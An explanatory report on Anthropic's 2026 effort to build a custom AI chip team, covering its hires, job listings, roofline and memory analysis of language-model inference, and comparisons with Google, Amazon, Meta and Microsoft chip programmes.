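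On 6 June Clive Chan announced a move from OpenAI to Anthropic, becoming Anthropic's first known hire from a rival's chip programme. Chan had been the second person to join OpenAI's custom chip programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* describes an earlier job at Tesla, where Chan worked on a custom training chip's software, on planning the data centre together with the hardware, and on number formats that save energy. Chan's experience is close to that of the engineers Anthropic later said it wanted, who can work on both the chip and what runs on it.

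At the time it was unclear what Anthropic had hired Chan to do. Chan's LinkedIn profile gave the role as "perplexity per picojoule". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, so the goal was to get as much as possible out of each unit of energy. As The Decoder noted, an engineer could pursue that with a new chip or with better software for existing ones. In a post quoted by Pulse 2.0, Chan also wrote of wanting to "climb a new mountain from the bottom again". This is weak evidence that the job was a new chip programme rather than TPU software, which Anthropic had been working on for years.

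Some headlines made Chan sound more senior than Chan's job title indicated. Telecom Live's *OpenAI’s Custom Chips lead Clive Chan leaves, joins Anthropic* is an example, but the article gives Chan's title at both companies as Member of Technical Staff.

Chan's career gives a second estimate of how long a first chip takes. SemiAnalysis's count of 16 months for OpenAI began in mid-2024, but Chan had joined OpenAI in January 2024, 22 months before tape-out. If Anthropic also took 22 months from Chan's arrival, it would reach tape-out in April 2028, a few months later than the estimate based on SemiAnalysis's count.

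### The statement of 5 August

In July, The Information reported that Anthropic had held talks with Samsung about manufacturing. Anthropic first commented publicly on Wednesday 5 August, when a spokesperson gave Business Insider a short statement.

Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* reported that Anthropic was building an in-house team to design custom chips for Claude and was looking for engineers with experience "across the hardware and software stack". They would help design the chips and the models together, so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need". Anthropic described custom chips as the latest step in a multi-chip approach that it had always taken and would continue, with hardware from AWS, Google, Nvidia and AMD still central.

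Anthropic's statement confirmed that it had a team, but not that it had a design. The Next Web went slightly further, saying in its headline that Anthropic was already designing chips. Two job notices from the same days suggest that the work was at its first stage. In one, Anthropic sought engineers to keep the specifications coherent "as the architecture converges", and in the other, a manager to run the programme from the definition of the architecture onward. Reuters' source had said in April that there was no team, and in August Anthropic still warned applicants in the second notice that "there is no process to inherit".

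In April and May, Anthropic had named Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs as hardware it used, and in August it added AMD. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic placed an initial order worth about $250 million with Fractile, a British chip start-up that was not on the list. Anthropic had an obvious reason to reassure its suppliers, since the same statement announced a possible competitor to their chips, but the contracts it had signed make the reassurance believable. The April agreement with Amazon alone commits it to spend more than $100 billion over ten years.

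Reuters again linked the project to the chip shortage, but in the reported statement Anthropic gave only speed and efficiency as the project's aims. In its job notice for a programme manager, the company called hardware "one of the most direct levers we have on capability, cost, and reliability". Supply may well have been a motive too, though Anthropic did not give it as one in these texts.

### What the job listing implies

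The main job listing, for a "Silicon Engineer", covered eight fields. The table explains each field and summarises what the listing and the programme manager's notice indicate about who would do the work. Several entries come from sample projects, so they show intentions rather than settled arrangements.

| Field | What its engineers do | Likely division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end design | Write the code that specifies the chip's logic | Anthropic writes it and passes releases to a design partner |
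| Pre-silicon verification | Check the code against the specification | Anthropic develops its own methods, including formal proofs |
| Physical design | Place the circuits and wire them together | Anthropic tries out critical blocks; a partner probably does the full layout |
| Design for test | Add circuits that help test machines find faulty chips | Anthropic sets the strategy and agrees the handover with a partner |
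| Analog and mixed-signal | Build circuits that work with continuous voltages, such as fast links | Anthropic selects ready-made link circuits and checks them on the first chips |
| Technology and foundry | Choose the process node and work with the foundry | An outside foundry manufactures |
| CAD and design infrastructure | Set up and maintain the design software | Anthropic builds the tools for the early stages from nothing |
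| Packaging, signal and power integrity | Mount the dies and keep signals and voltages clean | Outside firms package and test |

The eight fields cover nearly the whole path from logic to finished package, but the team is so small that Anthropic is very unlikely to want to do almost everything itself, as Nvidia does. Anthropic told applicants that each would be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface", and by early November the team had 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). That is about two people per field if they are spread evenly.

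Two people cannot do the physical design of a large accelerator, but they can judge whether a partner is doing it well. The listing is for candidates with experience of outside design firms, foundries and test companies, including "reviewing their work and holding a technical bar". A partner might report that a wider path to memory would make the chip too large. An engineer at Anthropic who has run a trial layout can check that claim, while a company without such an engineer has to accept it or pay another firm for a second opinion.

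The list also includes "technology and foundry". Anthropic would have less need for its own specialist in manufacturing processes if it left everything after the architecture to a design partner. The programme manager would deal with the foundry, the packaging firms and the sellers of circuit blocks as well as the design partner. Anthropic seems to want its own relationship with each of them, so that it could change one partner without starting again.

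The role pays $320,000 to $485,000 a year, so 15 engineers in the middle of that range would cost about $6 million a year before shares. Industry sources told Reuters that designing an advanced AI chip can cost roughly half a billion dollars. Three years of those salaries would be less than 4 percent of that. Unless the team grows a great deal, most of the money will be spent, and much of the work done, outside Anthropic.

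With so few people, mistakes by any one of them are expensive, which helps explain why Anthropic insisted on experience. Applicants had to have contributed directly to a chip that taped out and shipped. The listing describes the job as one for "someone who has shipped silicon, has a realistic relationship with schedules". Candidates for programme manager needed at least eight years in such work and had to be able to say where an earlier project had slipped and what they did about it. A graduate can learn to write logic in a few years, but understanding how a failed first version delays a project requires having been through one.

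Anthropic also preferred candidates who knew accelerators, had helped start a chip team, and had deep expertise in memory, on-chip connections, number formats or low-power design. Knowledge of the model is most useful in these areas of accelerator design. An engineer choosing a number format, for instance, needs to know how much precision Claude can lose before its answers get worse, and would work with Anthropic's inference and kernel teams to find out. A separate role, training Claude to design chips, paid more, at $500,000 to $850,000, according to Digital Citizen's *Anthropic Offers Up to $850,000 for Engineers Teaching AI to Design Chips*.

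### Amir Salek

The listing sought people who could work without a large organisation behind them. On Friday 21 August, Anthropic confirmed that Amir Salek, who had built such an organisation as a founder of Google's TPU programme, was joining its compute team and would report to James Bradbury, its head of compute. Salek worked at Nvidia before joining Google. He ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and then worked at the private equity firm Cerberus, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*.

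Bloomberg described Salek's appointment as groundwork for Anthropic's own semiconductors, which is the natural reading given Salek's background. Anthropic confirmed only Salek's place on the team responsible for all of its compute. That team also has to obtain and run TPUs and Trainium chips, so someone with inside knowledge of the TPU would be valuable there even if Anthropic never made a chip.

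Bloomberg also credits Salek with delivering the first seven generations of TPU, a claim that Benzinga's *Google’s Chip Veteran Just Joined Anthropic* (2026) traces to Salek's LinkedIn profile. Google's seventh generation is Ironwood, which reached customers in 2025, three years after Salek left. Salek may be counting variants of a chip separately, or including designs that were only beginning in 2022. Either way, Salek has taken several accelerators from planning to large-scale use in data centres, which very few people have done.

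Chan knows how a small team at an AI lab gets a first chip designed with an outside partner, while Salek knows how a company keeps producing new generations. Anthropic will need Salek's experience if it wants more than one chip, since an accelerator designed around today's models may work poorly for the models of 2030.

### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic did not give a date for the chip, name a manufacturer or design partner, or say how many chips it wants. It also did not say whether the chip is for training, inference or both.

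Several reports, including The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) and Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*, said the company had not disclosed whether it would manufacture the chips itself. The job notices list the foundry among the outside firms, which largely settles the question. The Next Web wrote that the chip would be an option Anthropic "controls entirely", which is wrong because the programme depends on outside firms at many stages.

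Other headlines included guesses about details Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026), published on 7 August, made two claims in its title that Anthropic's statement does not support. Anthropic had not called the chips inference chips, and it had named Nvidia as one of four suppliers that would remain central. The rest of the headline described Samsung as the reported manufacturing partner, but The Information had reported only talks. The article's summary also called the multi-chip strategy new, although Claude had been running on three companies' chips for years.

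The guess that the chip is for inference may still turn out to be right. SiliconANGLE reached the same conclusion from general economics, since answering users is often an AI company's largest computing cost. The job notices provide somewhat more specific evidence, since both name Anthropic's inference and kernel teams as partners in designing hardware and software together, and neither names a team that trains models. But the main listing opens by mentioning both training and inference, and both need kernels. A chip built for inference could also do the decode work in reinforcement learning, which is a form of training.

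## What designing the chip and the model together can gain

Anthropic says it is designing a chip alongside Claude so that Claude will run faster and more efficiently on it. SiliconANGLE explained that off-the-shelf accelerators often have slightly more or less memory than a model needs. A bigger mismatch is usually between how fast a chip calculates and how fast it reads its memory. Engineers estimate the size of this mismatch with the roofline model, which takes little more than division.

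### The roofline model

A chip running a language model fetches numbers from memory and calculates with them. It can do both at once, fetching the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so the slower job sets the pace. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

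Every task has a ratio of operations performed to bytes moved to or from memory, and every chip has a ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, called its balance point. If the task's ratio is below the balance point, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory. If it is above, arithmetic speed is the limit and faster memory would not help. On a graph of attainable speed against the task's ratio, speed rises in a straight line up to the balance point and is flat beyond it.

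An illustrative chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 5 terabytes a second has a balance point of 400 operations per byte. If it runs Meta's LLaMA 3-70B with each of the model's 70 billion weights stored in one byte, it has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token. The reading takes 14 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request, at two operations per weight, takes only 0.07 milliseconds.

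Each additional request in the batch adds two operations per byte, but the chip doesn't have to read any more weights. At 200 requests, the chip does 400 operations per byte, and reading and arithmetic both take 14 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 71 tokens a second, the same as a single user would, and the chip produces about 14,000 a second in total. Beyond 200 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so each new request slows down all the others.

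Real chips have more than one balance point because they contain several kinds of arithmetic unit. *All About Rooflines*, part of an online guide to scaling models, puts the balance point at about 240 operations per byte for a TPU's matrix unit, but only about 3 for the TPU v5p's vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication. The balance point also tends to rise from one generation to the next, as it did between Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. At Ironwood's balance point of 626 operations per byte, a batch needs about 313 requests.

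### How long conversations change the answer

This calculation leaves out each conversation's key-value cache. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the cache as a variable load on top of the fixed load of reading the weights.

The model's dimensions determine the size of the cache. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, LLaMA 3-70B has 80 layers, each with eight sets of one key and one value, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. The cache therefore holds 163,840 numbers for every token in the conversation, which take up 164 kilobytes at one byte each. The chip does about 16 operations on each byte of cache, because eight of the model's attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens) share each set. The table shows the effect on a batch of 200.

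| Tokens in each conversation | Data read per step (gigabytes) | Reading time (milliseconds) | Arithmetic time (milliseconds) | Share of time arithmetic units are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache ignored | 70 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 103 | 21 | 14 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 398 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 3,347 | 669 | 40 | 6% |

The longer conversations would not fit in one chip's memory. If several chips shared the work evenly, the times would shrink but the percentages would stay the same, apart from the effect of delays in the links between chips.

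At 1,000 tokens, the operator can still fill the arithmetic units by raising the batch to about 360 requests. Above roughly 2,200 tokens, no batch is large enough to fill them, because each new request adds more reading time than arithmetic time. A coding session or a long document easily exceeds that length, so many of the illustrative chip's arithmetic units sit idle during such work. The chip's designers could replace some of those units with a wider path to memory, or the model's designers could shrink the cache.

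### Attention design and memory

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its DeepSeek-V3 model around the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to comply with regulations. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of these chips. DeepSeek-V3 shrinks the cache by compressing keys and values into one short vector per layer for each token, a method called multi-head latent attention, whereas most models store them for separate heads or groups of heads.

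With 16-bit numbers, DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes of cache per token. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B needs 328 kilobytes, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B needs 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the illustrative chip would take 1.4 milliseconds per step to read DeepSeek-V3's cache and 10.3 milliseconds to read LLaMA's. The cache sizes are exact, but speed also depends on everything else a model does.

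Attention design also affects which chip is best. When attention heads share stored data, the chip does more arithmetic on each byte it reads, so a model with a compressed cache makes better use of a chip with a high balance point. A team that settled the chip's architecture before choosing its attention method could end up with a chip that has the wrong balance point.

Memory size and bandwidth also have to fit each other. Dividing size by bandwidth gives the time the chip needs to read its whole memory once. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, puts this at about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin (288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes a second) and says it has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of high-bandwidth memory. The figures given earlier work out to 26 milliseconds for Ironwood and 33 for Trainium2, so designers vary it.

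If a company wants every user to get 100 tokens a second, each step can last at most 10 milliseconds. At 5 terabytes a second, the chip can read only 50 gigabytes in that time. Any further memory is useful only for data the chip does not need at every step, such as the caches of conversations waiting for the user to reply. A company that knows its model's size and target speed can buy the right amount of memory, while Nvidia has to choose one amount for all its customers.

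Ma and Patterson propose a more radical split, in which the weights sit in stacked flash memory and the cache stays in ordinary high-bandwidth memory. Frequent writes wear out flash, but weights don't change during inference. By their rough figures, a flash stack would hold 512 gigabytes, against 48 for a current stack, and both would read at 1,638 gigabytes a second. Reading a full flash stack would take about 0.3 seconds, which is far too slow to do for every token, so the idea suits very large models that use only a small part of their weights at each step.

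Simulations also suggest that general-purpose chips have more bandwidth than some work needs. In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) simulated BLOOM-176B, an older open model, running on an H100. Cutting the memory bandwidth by 40 percent made prefill (reading the prompt) only 17 percent slower. Halving the arithmetic capacity made decode (writing the answer) only 22 percent slower.

### Number formats

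A shorter number format helps on both sides of the roofline. With 4-bit weights, the illustrative chip would read LLaMA 3-70B in 7 milliseconds instead of 14, which would nearly double the speed for a small batch with short conversations. The chip's maximum output would increase only if its circuits could also do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit.

Using fewer bits risks a loss of accuracy. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training, where 16 bits had been usual. Zhao and colleagues first tested this on two versions of DeepSeek-V2, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and found that accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percent relative to 16-bit training.

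DeepSeek had to work around the chip to get that result. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so DeepSeek gives every strip of 128 activations (the intermediate values in a calculation) and every block of 128 by 128 weights its own scaling factor. The H800's matrix units cannot apply these factors, so partial results have to move to other cores for scaling, which wastes time. The matrix units also keep only 13 fraction bits when they add products, which affects the stability of large training runs.

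DeepSeek wanted to compress messages between chips with a second format, which stores the logarithms of numbers, spaced evenly between the smallest and largest value in each strip. In tests on models of about 7 billion weights, it gave better training accuracy at 8 bits than the two standard 8-bit formats, and at 10 bits it was about as good as a 16-bit format. But the H800 is slow at logarithms and exponentials, and the conversion could have added 50 to 100 percent overhead to communication, so DeepSeek left the format out of the finished model.

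This is the clearest published case of a model developer missing a gain because it did not control the chip. A conversion circuit would probably take little silicon, and a company with its own design could add one. But suppliers also respond to such needs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, supports number formats with built-in scaling factors. Anthropic would gain much more from a head start or an unusual format that suits Claude than from a format that every developer wants.

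### Experts and the links between chips

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

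This saves a lot of arithmetic, but it makes the arithmetic units harder to use fully. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so the average expert processes one token in 32. To give each expert 200 tokens at a time, the illustrative system would need about 6,400 simultaneous requests. *Entries for July 14, 2026* estimates a smaller batch of about 2,000 for one rack of chips, and estimates that this is a thousandth of Google's Gemini traffic. A provider as large as Anthropic can probably fill either batch.

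The experts must also be spread across many chips, so tokens travel between chips in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed at which a model like theirs could write if each chip held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, a chip sends every token to nine experts (eight chosen for that token and one that all tokens use) and collects the results, transferring about 6 megabytes in all. This takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. Two batches take turns so that one can calculate while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer. The 61 layers then take 14.8 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 67 tokens a second.

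With the links in Nvidia's GB200 rack, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds and about 1,200 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower because the calculation leaves out delays and the work that long conversations require. But it shows that faster links can speed up such a model more than faster arithmetic can.

DeepSeek could not change the links between its chips, so it changed how its model routes tokens to experts. Data moves at an effective 160 gigabytes a second inside a server of eight H800s, and at 40 between servers. The company placed 32 experts on each of eight servers and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of those servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the fast links then pass it to the right chips. It therefore makes at most four slow trips instead of eight. The drawback is that the router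 can no longer choose its eight experts freely.

Even so, up to 20 cores on each H800 handled communication during training. The similar H100 has 132 cores, so this is about 15 percent of the chip's cores. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips include a separate processor for this traffic.

DeepSeek made these gains on chips it bought, so they are strong evidence for fitting a model to an existing chip, which Anthropic can already do with Trainium and TPUs, but weaker evidence for designing a new chip. Designing its own chip would let Anthropic include the parts that DeepSeek could only recommend, such as matrix units that apply scaling factors and the communication processor.

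### Separate chips for reading and writing

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so a company could design a chip for each. Many operators, including DeepSeek, already run the two phases on separate groups of identical chips. Zhang and colleagues designed a separate chip for each phase by modifying the H100. Their prefill chip has larger grids of arithmetic units and GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. Their decode chip keeps the high-bandwidth memory but has smaller grids and caches.

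In simulation, the prefill chip was 8 percent faster at prefill than a modelled H100, and its hardware cost 52 percent less. The decode chip reached 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with a 28 percent lower power rating. Zhang and colleagues then simulated whole clusters on records of real requests, at 70 requests a second. For coding, 18 prefill machines and seven decode machines handled the same load as 25 H100 machines, at 41 percent lower hardware cost. For conversation, which has longer answers, hardware cost was 19 percent lower.

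Most of that saving comes from prefill. Zhang and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of an H100 at $1,035 and of the decode chip at $907. The decode chip costs nearly as much because it still needs the expensive memory. By those figures, the prefill machines account for about nine-tenths of the saving on coding. Specialising for decode mainly saves power. The estimates leave out the cost of designing two chips, although the two would share much of their structure and software.

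A decode chip with fewer arithmetic units may also lose the speedup from predicting tokens ahead. DeepSeek-V3 can predict an extra token at each step and check that prediction while it computes the next token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of the predictions were correct, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. Checking adds little time because decode usually leaves arithmetic units idle, but a chip with fewer units has less idle capacity for it, especially with a large batch.

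OpenAI considered the same problem and chose one chip for both phases. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives two reasons: moving a conversation's data between separate chips takes time, and the balance between reading and writing shifts when a model works through a task in many steps. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, so a co-designed chip can gain much without splitting the phases. However, part of that lead comes from a newer generation of memory.

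### Models may change faster than chips

The main argument against fitting a chip closely to a model is that chips take years to develop. At OpenAI's pace, a chip that Anthropic started in August 2026 would reach data centres in large numbers around the end of 2029 and then need to stay useful for several years, so its architects would have to guess what Claude will need in 2030.

Wrong guesses about future models have hurt chip companies before, as when language models outgrew the on-chip memory of Cerebras's and Groq's chips. The obvious guess today is that models will need ever more memory and bandwidth, because reasoning models, long contexts and mixtures of experts all increase those needs. But Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which write all the tokens of an answer at once and then refine them over several rounds, would need more arithmetic instead. If Claude became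 such a model, a chip with little capacity for arithmetic would be poorly suited to it. Zhao and colleagues mention research on replacements for standard attention, such as Mamba-2, whose computing demands grow much more slowly with the length of the text. These could make a very large memory for caches unnecessary.

General-purpose chips can also go out of date. *RoofLang* (2026) simulates Nvidia's H200 and GH200 as processing 4-bit numbers at the same speed as 8-bit numbers, because neither chip has native 4-bit arithmetic. A customer who rents such chips can switch to a newer type when the contract ends, but a company with its own design has to wait for the next version and has already paid for the current one.

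One reply is to make the chip programmable and reasonably balanced. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general inference chip, rejecting the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI reports that within two months its engineers, with help from its coding model, had three open models running at high performance, none of which were in the original production plan. For some parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. If AI makes software this much easier to adapt, a new model architecture threatens an existing chip less than it did a few years ago.

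Zhang and colleagues tested the same reply in simulation by running two later models on clusters planned for BLOOM-176B. The models were Llama3-70B, whose attention heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V2, which has a compressed cache and a mixture of experts. The clusters still saved 22 to 43 percent of hardware cost compared with H100s. Changing the type of request did more harm. A cluster planned for conversation saved only 11 percent on coding, and one planned for coding saved 23 percent on conversation but needed 7 percent more power. The clusters could adapt to these changes because each type of chip could also do the other's work.

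This reply is convincing for changes of that size. All three models generate one token at a time and read from a cache, so the test does not cover a change as large as switching to diffusion. Software can rearrange the work on a chip, but it cannot add bandwidth, memory or a missing number format. A chip that suits every model also loses some of the gain, since it is more like the ones Nvidia already sells.

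A developer also knows its own plans. Amazon and Nvidia have to guess what their customers will want, while Anthropic's chip architects can ask the people who will train the next Claude. That is an advantage for about a year or two, but no laboratory knows which methods will work best in 2030. Anthropic could make sure its chip still suits Claude by keeping Claude within the chip's limits, as DeepSeek did with its routing, but it would risk missing a better architecture that a competitor was free to use.

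Anthropic's multi-chip approach reduces the risk, since a new model can run on other hardware while Anthropic's own chip serves older or smaller models. But it limits how closely engineers can fit Claude to any one chip.

The sensible choices are therefore features that would help almost any likely model, such as fast links, built-in scaling for short number formats and a processor for communication. Cutting the chip's arithmetic capacity to fit today's decode phase is much riskier, because it helps only if Claude still generates text in roughly the same way when the chip arrives.

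### Whether training or inference gains more

Claude's architecture is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much Claude would gain from a co-designed chip. The roofline calculation requires the number of weights Claude uses per token, the size of its cache, its number formats and the typical length of its conversations. The cache per token alone differs by a factor of seven among the three open models that Zhao and colleagues compared. The published results show which kinds of gain are possible, but any percentage for Claude would be a guess.

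Inference generally has more to gain than training. Training usually lies above the balance point, where the high arithmetic speed of general-purpose chips is an advantage, while decode lies far below it. Inference is also a steadier workload, because a company may serve one model for months while its researchers keep changing their training runs. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, and that inference versions had historically been scaled-down training systems. Jalapeño, a custom chip, appeared later that year.

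Training can still gain from shorter number formats and better links, as DeepSeek's results show. Reinforcement learning would also gain from faster decoding, for the reasons Ontiveros and colleagues gave when discussing Trainium2.

A chip that both trains and runs models needs some compromises. For example, training needs more precise arithmetic than inference, and the extra precision takes up chip area. Anthropic may still want such a chip. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) relays a November report by The Information that the chips would help both train and run Claude. If that means every kind of training, Anthropic will need a more balanced design than the inference chip some outlets expected in August. If it means mainly reinforcement learning, a chip built for fast decode could do much of both jobs.

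## How the effort compares with other AI developers' chips

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla started designing AI chips before Anthropic did. Google put its first one into service after 15 months, while Microsoft took about seven years to get one into regular use, so Anthropic has no standard schedule to plan around.

| Developer and chip | Work began | First chip in regular use | Team size | Design partner | Foundry | Purpose | Volume | What it replaced |
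|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | 2013 | 2015, after 15 months | Unknown | Broadcom | TSMC | Inference at first, later also training | Total unknown; up to 1 million for Anthropic alone | Server processors and GPUs |
| Amazon, Inferentia and Trainium | 2015 | 2019, after about 4 years | Unknown | Marvell, Alchip | TSMC | Inference and training | Nearly half a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier | Some Nvidia GPUs |
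| Meta, MTIA | 2020 | By 2024, after about 4 years | Unknown | Broadcom | TSMC | Ranking posts and ads | In 16 data-centre regions by April 2024 | Some GPUs and server processors |
| Microsoft, Maia | 2019 | 2026, after about 7 years | Unknown | Unconfirmed | TSMC | Inference | Iowa first, then Phoenix | Some Nvidia GPUs |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 2024 | Planned for the end of 2026, after nearly 3 years | 40 in September 2025 | Broadcom | TSMC | Inference | Engineering samples | Nothing yet |
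| Tesla, car chip | 2016 | 2019, after about 3 years | Unknown | None known | Samsung | Inference in cars | Millions | Nvidia's car computers |
| Tesla, Dojo | By 2019 | 2023, on a small scale | Unknown | None known | TSMC | Training | Small | Very little |
| Anthropic | 2026 | None | 15 in November 2026 | Not named | Not named | Reportedly training and inference | None | Nothing; meant to add to suppliers' chips |

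The starting dates are only roughly comparable. Amazon's is the year it bought Annapurna Labs, whose engineers first worked on other kinds of chips, and Google's is the year it decided it needed the TPU.

### Google's TPU

Google considered making chips for neural networks as early as 2006, but the few programs that needed them could run on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would double the load on those data centres. Adding enough ordinary processors would have been very expensive. Google wanted a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and it designed, verified, built and deployed one in 15 months (Jouppi, Young et al., *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, 2017).

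The TPU was quick to make partly because it did so little. It ran only inference, on 8-bit whole numbers, and Google chose a well-established 28 nm process. It sat on a card that plugged into an existing server, which sent it instructions, so Google did not have to design new racks or a complete processor.

Jouppi and colleagues tested Google's TPU on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of the inference work in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU and about 30 times as fast as an Intel server processor, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Nvidia replied that its newer P40 was about twice as fast as the TPU. But Google could not have bought a P40 in 2015, so the K80 was the right comparison for judging Google's decision, though not for advising a buyer in 2017.

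Even this successful chip had memory that was too slow for its computing power. It could do about 2,700 operations for each byte it read from memory, more than four times Ironwood's figure, and four of the six networks were limited by memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed. Google could make this mistake and still succeed because the processors it was replacing suited neural networks so badly. Anthropic doesn't have that margin for error, since its chip will have to improve on TPUs and Trainium chips that already do the same job well.

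Google has since used TPUs to train its Gemini models, and the line includes chips for both training and inference, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes. Google also rents TPUs to other companies, and Anthropic is among the largest of these customers. But Google no longer leads on every measure. In August 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's Jalapeño had beaten every Google chip they had been able to test. Jalapeño will also have HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, before either the TPU or Trainium.

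### Amazon and Meta

Annapurna's first AI chip for Amazon, Inferentia, reached AWS customers in 2019, and Trainium followed in 2022. Customers were slow to adopt them because most had software written for Nvidia's chips and little reason to rewrite it. In 2024, Business Insider reported, citing an internal Amazon document, that customers had used Trainium only 0.5 percent as much as Nvidia GPUs the year before. Trainium became a large programme once Anthropic was willing to rewrite its software for the chip, which allowed Amazon to install hundreds of thousands of them.

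A company that makes a chip for itself has a customer from the start, but the chip can still fail. Meta designs chips to run its own services, and it dropped an early inference chip that, according to Reuters, did badly in a small trial. Meta cancelled the wider rollout in 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs.

Meta then reworked its plans and presented a chip named MTIA in 2023. By April 2024, a second version was running in 16 of its data-centre regions. Meta uses these chips to choose which posts and ads to show, which requires many lookups of small pieces of data in enormous tables but fairly little arithmetic. A chip that does this well may not run a large language model well. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Meta was testing its first training chip on a small scale, the stage at which the earlier chip had failed.

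Shan and colleagues wrote that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes had yet to succeed despite years of work. That seems too harsh on Meta's ranking chips, but is closer to the truth for language models. They used the comparison to argue that avoiding Nvidia's profit margin doesn't make a custom chip worthwhile unless the chip also works well.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft started work on its first AI chip in 2019 and revealed it as Maia 100 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. By then the design was out of date. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*, which summarises a report by The Information, says Microsoft designed the chip for image processing, before language models became the main work of its data centres. In mid-2025 Microsoft was reportedly still using the chip only for internal tests. Microsoft also planned a separate training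 chip but scrapped it in early 2024.

Microsoft's second chip, code-named Braga, was due in data centres in 2025 but slipped by at least six months. The Information's sources blamed design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover. Microsoft added features that OpenAI had asked for, which made the design unstable in simulation, but managers kept to the original date for freezing the design. The pressure led to a wave of resignations.

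Microsoft introduced Braga in January 2026 as Maia 200, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. Microsoft said in *Maia 200* that the chip was already installed near Des Moines, Iowa, with a site near Phoenix to follow, and that it would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among other models. Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) that it was unclear when Azure customers could rent it.

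Microsoft called Maia 200 the most powerful chip designed by any of the big cloud companies, with three times the 4-bit performance of Trainium3. That comparison favors Maia because Trainium3 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8. At 8 bits, Maia runs at 5 petaflops, about twice as fast as Trainium3 and less than 10 percent faster than Ironwood. The published comparison left out Nvidia, but Microsoft said Maia 200 gave 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was using. That is a better measure of whether the chip was worth making, though nobody outside the company can check the figure.

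The next version, Maia 300, may finally be produced in large volumes. Microsoft presented it on 12 October in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026). InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft will install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference system for its own products. Outside engineers have questioned Microsoft's figure for tokens per watt. The Information's sources had expected Microsoft to catch up with Nvidia on that measure no earlier than Maia 300.

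Anthropic could run into the same kind of trouble as Braga. Its chip designers will work beside people who train Claude, who will keep having new ideas for what the chip should do. At some point the engineers will have to refuse further changes or accept a delay.

### Tesla and SpaceX

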